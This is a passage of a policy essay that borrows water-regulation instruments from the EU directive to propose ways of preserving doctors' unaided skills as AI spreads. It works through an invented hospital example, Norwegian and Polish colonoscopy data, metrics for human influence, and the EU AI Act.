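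Some researchers hope to find the boundary in the behaviour of the system itself. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which human skill drops abruptly once AI becomes capable enough, and is hard to recover after the AI is taken away. MIT describes a model in which accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and the stock of shared knowledge has a critical threshold. A government could set its boundary safely above such a point. So far, though, the thresholds come from the models' assumptions, and the Norwegian doctors showed no sudden or lasting loss. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question. They also say there is no compelling vision yet of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence, which is what a definition of "good" would have to describe.

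Doctors have jobs to protect, and hospitals save money by not training, so neither should set the boundary alone. Patients bear most of the risk, but in this example they have no organisation that knows how many doctors are left.

### The worst score and the average

The Norwegian data show how much the outcome depends on the method of combining results. The ratios below compare each doctor's unaided detection rate after using AI with the same doctor's rate before. The 0.80 boundary is still invented.

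| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | After giving it up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 20 of 91 (22.0%) | 3 of 25 (12.0%) | 0.55 |
| Largest fall among doctors with at least 50 later examinations | 78 of 216 (36.1%) | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 0.79 |
| Largest rise | 13 of 91 (14.3%) | 13 of 47 (27.7%) | 1.94 |
| All 13 together | 520 of 1,753 (29.7%) | 457 of 1,521 (30.0%) | 1.01 |

The group passes easily when judged by its average but fails when judged by its worst doctor, even if the doctors who did few examinations at the end are excluded. The average hides the fact that six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. A patient whose doctor has got worse doesn't benefit from another doctor's improvement.

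But the worst score here is mostly noise. If the first doctor's true rate had stayed at 22%, he or she would still have had about a 17% chance of finding polyps in three or fewer of 25 patients. With 13 doctors, one such result is likely even if nobody has lost skill. The patients also changed between the phases, particularly those of the less experienced doctors.

One-out-all-out makes more sense across different kinds of requirement, which is how the directive uses it. Suppose that after ten years without new doctors, the country scores 0.95 for unaided detection, 0.97 for avoiding false alarms and 0.67 for the number of doctors, because only 1,000 of 1,500 remain. The average, 0.86, is good, but the worst score, 0.67, is not. The worst score is the better basis for a verdict, because 1,000 excellent readers still can't get through 60,000 scans in a day. For the 1,500 individual doctors,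 a government would do better to pool the results and set a minimum score for each doctor, with a retest before drawing conclusions.

### Drawing the basin

The slope of the land determines which farms drain into a lake, so officials can find the boundary of its catchment on a map. Skills have no comparable geographic boundary, because doctors move between regions, hospitals can send scans elsewhere to be read, and the same AI system may be in use in 50 countries.

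Suppose the 200 southern hospitals stop training while the 300 northern ones carry on. After ten years the north still has its 900 doctors, and the south has fallen from 600 to 400. The country has 1,300 of its original 1,500 doctors, a ratio of 0.87, which counts as good, but the south alone is at 0.67 and fails. A health minister who wants a good result can choose the country as the unit. Governments could redraw water bodies too, as Poland did, but they could not change which basin a river belongs to.

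The best unit for this example is probably the area within which hospitals could realistically send scans or doctors to one another in an emergency. Its boundary can be checked in practice, though it will change as hospitals reorganise.

The problem gets worse with scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that it can lose control through many small, often rational decisions to delegate. The EU could at least name an authority for the Danube's basin in each country, but there is nobody to receive a plan for human influence in general.

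### A duty not to worsen

The directive's duty to prevent deterioration takes the water's current condition as its starting point, so it needs no agreement about the ideal state. It would suit AI for the same reason. Every hospital would comply on the first day, and the duty would apply at once instead of in 15 years. In water, this duty also gave the Court of Justice its clearest ground for stopping projects.

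Regulators could also set conditions for hospitals more easily than for farms. A farmer may need no individual permission to spread slurry, but hospitals and medical devices generally need some form of official approval. A regulator could, for example, let a hospital use an AI system on condition that it tests its doctors' unaided reading each year and keeps its share of training places.

Testing one hospital at a time would not work well, though. A single colonoscopy centre would need about 820 unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Even the four Polish centres together had slightly fewer. Regulators would need to pool results from many hospitals or rely on test sets of old scans.

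Doctors are easier to count, but their number reacts very late. Suppose training takes five years, which the earlier version of this example left out, and that all the hospitals stop taking trainees today. Doctors already in training keep the total at 1,500 for five years, after which it falls by 50 a year and reaches the boundary of 1,200 in year 11. A rule borrowed from the groundwater provisions, which required action at 75% of the limit, would apply once three quarters of the acceptable loss had occurred, in the middle of year 10, with 1,275 doctors left. If hospitals resumed training then, the first new doctors would qualify five years later, when only 1,025 would remain.

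The government should therefore count how many trainees start each year, since that number drops to zero in the first year. Sampling the water just below the roots similarly detects nitrate before it reaches a well.

Counting new trainees also allows the calculation that most water plans left out. If a doctor works for 30 years, keeping 1,200 doctors takes 40 new ones a year, so each of 500 hospitals would train one every 12 or 13 years instead of every ten. Without such a share, no single hospital's decision would breach a duty not to worsen, which is the weakness the Weser ruling left.

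### Plans, exemptions and a common scale

A six-year plan would probably be too slow to keep up with changes in AI software, and too short for a training target. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, was published in June 2026, and tested one version of one company's software. A government that waited for such evidence would often be regulating a product that had already been replaced. It could review its rules for using AI every year or two but keep the training target fixed for much longer, because students need to know that the posts will exist.

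The plan's measures could include regular practice without AI. *The enrichment paradox* calls these exercises "fire drills" and points to the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should fly manually more often. In the paper's model, perfectly reliable AI surprisingly leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, presumably because it never fails and so never makes them practise. According to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026), some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

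Some hospitals would need exemptions. A small rural one may have nobody to supervise a trainee, and its patients may be much better off with AI than with no reader at all. Under the directive, more than half of all water bodies ended up with an exemption, and nothing in Article 4 limits how many can have one at once. The hospital version could include a limit derived from the boundary, which allows the country to lose 300 doctors. A hospital that never trains again eventually loses all three of its doctors, so at most 100 hospitals can have a permanent exemption. The 101st would have to wait for another to give up its exemption, and the remaining 400 would still have to replace every doctor who retires.

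If other countries adopted the scheme, they would need something like intercalibration from the start. The Polish researchers counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, while the Norwegians counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which the doctor measures by eye. Pedersen and colleagues cite a conversion factor of 0.68 for estimating the share of patients with adenomas from the share with polyps of any size. Applying it to Norway's 29.7% gives about 20%, well below Poland's 28.4%. But they think the factor for larger polyps may be closer to 1, which would put Norway slightly ahead. The patients also differed, so nobody can yet say which country's doctors were better. An intercalibration group would settle the question by having doctors from both countries read the same cases.

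Unlike algae, doctors can prepare for a test. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) discusses Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Campbell's law, that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more people put pressure on it and distort what it monitors. A hospital could drill its doctors on the official test set while their everyday reading of scans got worse. Officials could reduce the problem by changing the test scans every year and keeping them secret, but they would have to calibrate each new set against the old one.

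### Changing the software instead of 500 hospitals

Sewage works and phosphate-free detergents did more for water quality than plans for scattered farms. The hospital equivalent would be for the company to program the AI system to show its findings only after the doctor has recorded a reading. One update would make the change in all 500 hospitals, and their doctors would practise on every scan, though this would take some extra time. The change could fail if doctors look less carefully because they know a second opinion is coming. It also wouldn't work for colonoscopy, where the doctor has to act on the image immediately.

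Hospitals stopped training to save money, so no software update would bring back the trainees. The useful source here is the supplier's revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI-generated income progressively and using some of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Keeping 40 new doctors a year means having 200 in training at any time. If each costs €100,000 a year, the total is €20 million, or €40,000 per hospital, which a government could collect from a few suppliers through a levy on their licences. Hospitals would pay part of it through higher prices, but none could save money by leaving the training to others.

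### Targets nobody can meet

The directive's record is a serious argument against copying any of its instruments. In every round of plans, fewer than half of Europe's surface waters have reached good ecological status. When nearly everyone misses a target, governments can come to see missing it as normal, and can also lower their objectives in advance, as the Netherlands did. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to face the same problem, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

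The hospital scheme could easily produce such a target. In Singapore, senior resident radiologists caught 55.4% of cancers without AI, which is 0.81 of the consultants' rate. If the consultants' rate had been the reference for everyone, with a boundary of 0.85, the residents would have failed before AI had any effect on them. Water officials deal with this problem by sorting lakes into types, and a government could likewise set separate references for residents and consultants. But each such adjustment also gives the government a way to reclassify a failure as a pass.

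The water record supports part of this objection. The ambitious target did little by itself to reduce pollution from farms, and the exemptions let governments miss it with few consequences. But the target also obliged governments to measure their waters, and without those measurements nobody could have shown that the plans were falling short. A duty not to worsen avoids much of the problem, because everybody can meet it at first. But it could block a change that makes patients safer in order to preserve a skill that no longer matters. A government starting now would do best to begin with that duty, the count of new trainees and a limited number of exemptions, and to set a target for "good" only after several years of results.

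### Proposals for measuring human influence

Outside medicine, a few researchers have proposed ways to measure the influence itself. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make the most precise proposals in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They say that no widely accepted metrics exist and propose three based on "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can together settle an outcome. The metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and how many of their members are human.

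In breast screening, if two doctors must agree on each scan, the smallest decisive coalition is two people. If AI replaces the second reader, it is one person and one AI system. If the AI can clear normal scans alone, no person is needed for them, even though patients may get the same results or better ones. Moon and Boudreaux also warn about "agenda control", which here would mean that the AI chooses which scans reach a doctor at all. They recommend minimum numbers of people in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure, and tests of whether an organisation could return a task to people. Such a minimum would be a boundary for "good", and the test would come close to the reserve of doctors in the hospital example.

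The weakness of counting coalitions is that a doctor who approves every AI finding without looking still counts as a member. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, includes this kind of rubber-stamping among the signs of lost power. It argues that measures that only track how much people use AI, such as the share of code AI writes, have the opposite weakness, because heavy use may leave people more capable than before. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish disempowerment from merely deferring to an assistant.

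No real institution appears to have tried any of these proposals. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, aims to gather indicators for the economy, culture and society, but it monitors the influence of AI, so the LessWrong objection applies. Tests of doctors' unaided skill are more developed than anything available for voters, officials or company boards.

### Experimentalist oversight of AI

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, applies Sabel and Zeitlin's theory to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and argues that it describes the Act's likely influence abroad better than the idea that the EU sets a standard for the world to copy. Most of the Act sets procedures and leaves standards for later. National authorities supervise "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, while an AI Office in the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so experience may show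 which approach works better. Agencies, researchers, campaigners and companies are meant to write codes of practice together, an arrangement that resembles the working groups of the Common Implementation Strategy.

Crum judged the Act's design before much of it applied, so his article can't show that anybody has learned from it. The Act also lacks the part of the water law that matters most here. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, mainly by regulating individual systems and models, and Crum notes that it does not address AI's effects on workers and jobs, so the invented hospitals could each use a fully compliant system and still run out of doctors.

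The EU has already revised the Act. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the revision in autumn 2025, before the Act had fully come into force, and that commentators suspected pressure from the US government. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Experimentalist theory holds that revision should follow from experience, but governments had no experience of applying these duties because they had not started. Paz suggests that regulators could at least simulate a rule before adopting it and treat it as a hypothesis to revise.

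The Act's most openly experimental instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests an AI system under official supervision before selling it. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) treats technical sandboxes as the foundation of regulatory learning under the Act. In May 2026 the deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes had not yet passed, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported doubts about how effective they would be. A sandbox could test whether doctors keep their skills when they must make their own reading before the software gives its own, but it examines one system at a time, so a government could not use it to find out how many hospitals had stopped training.
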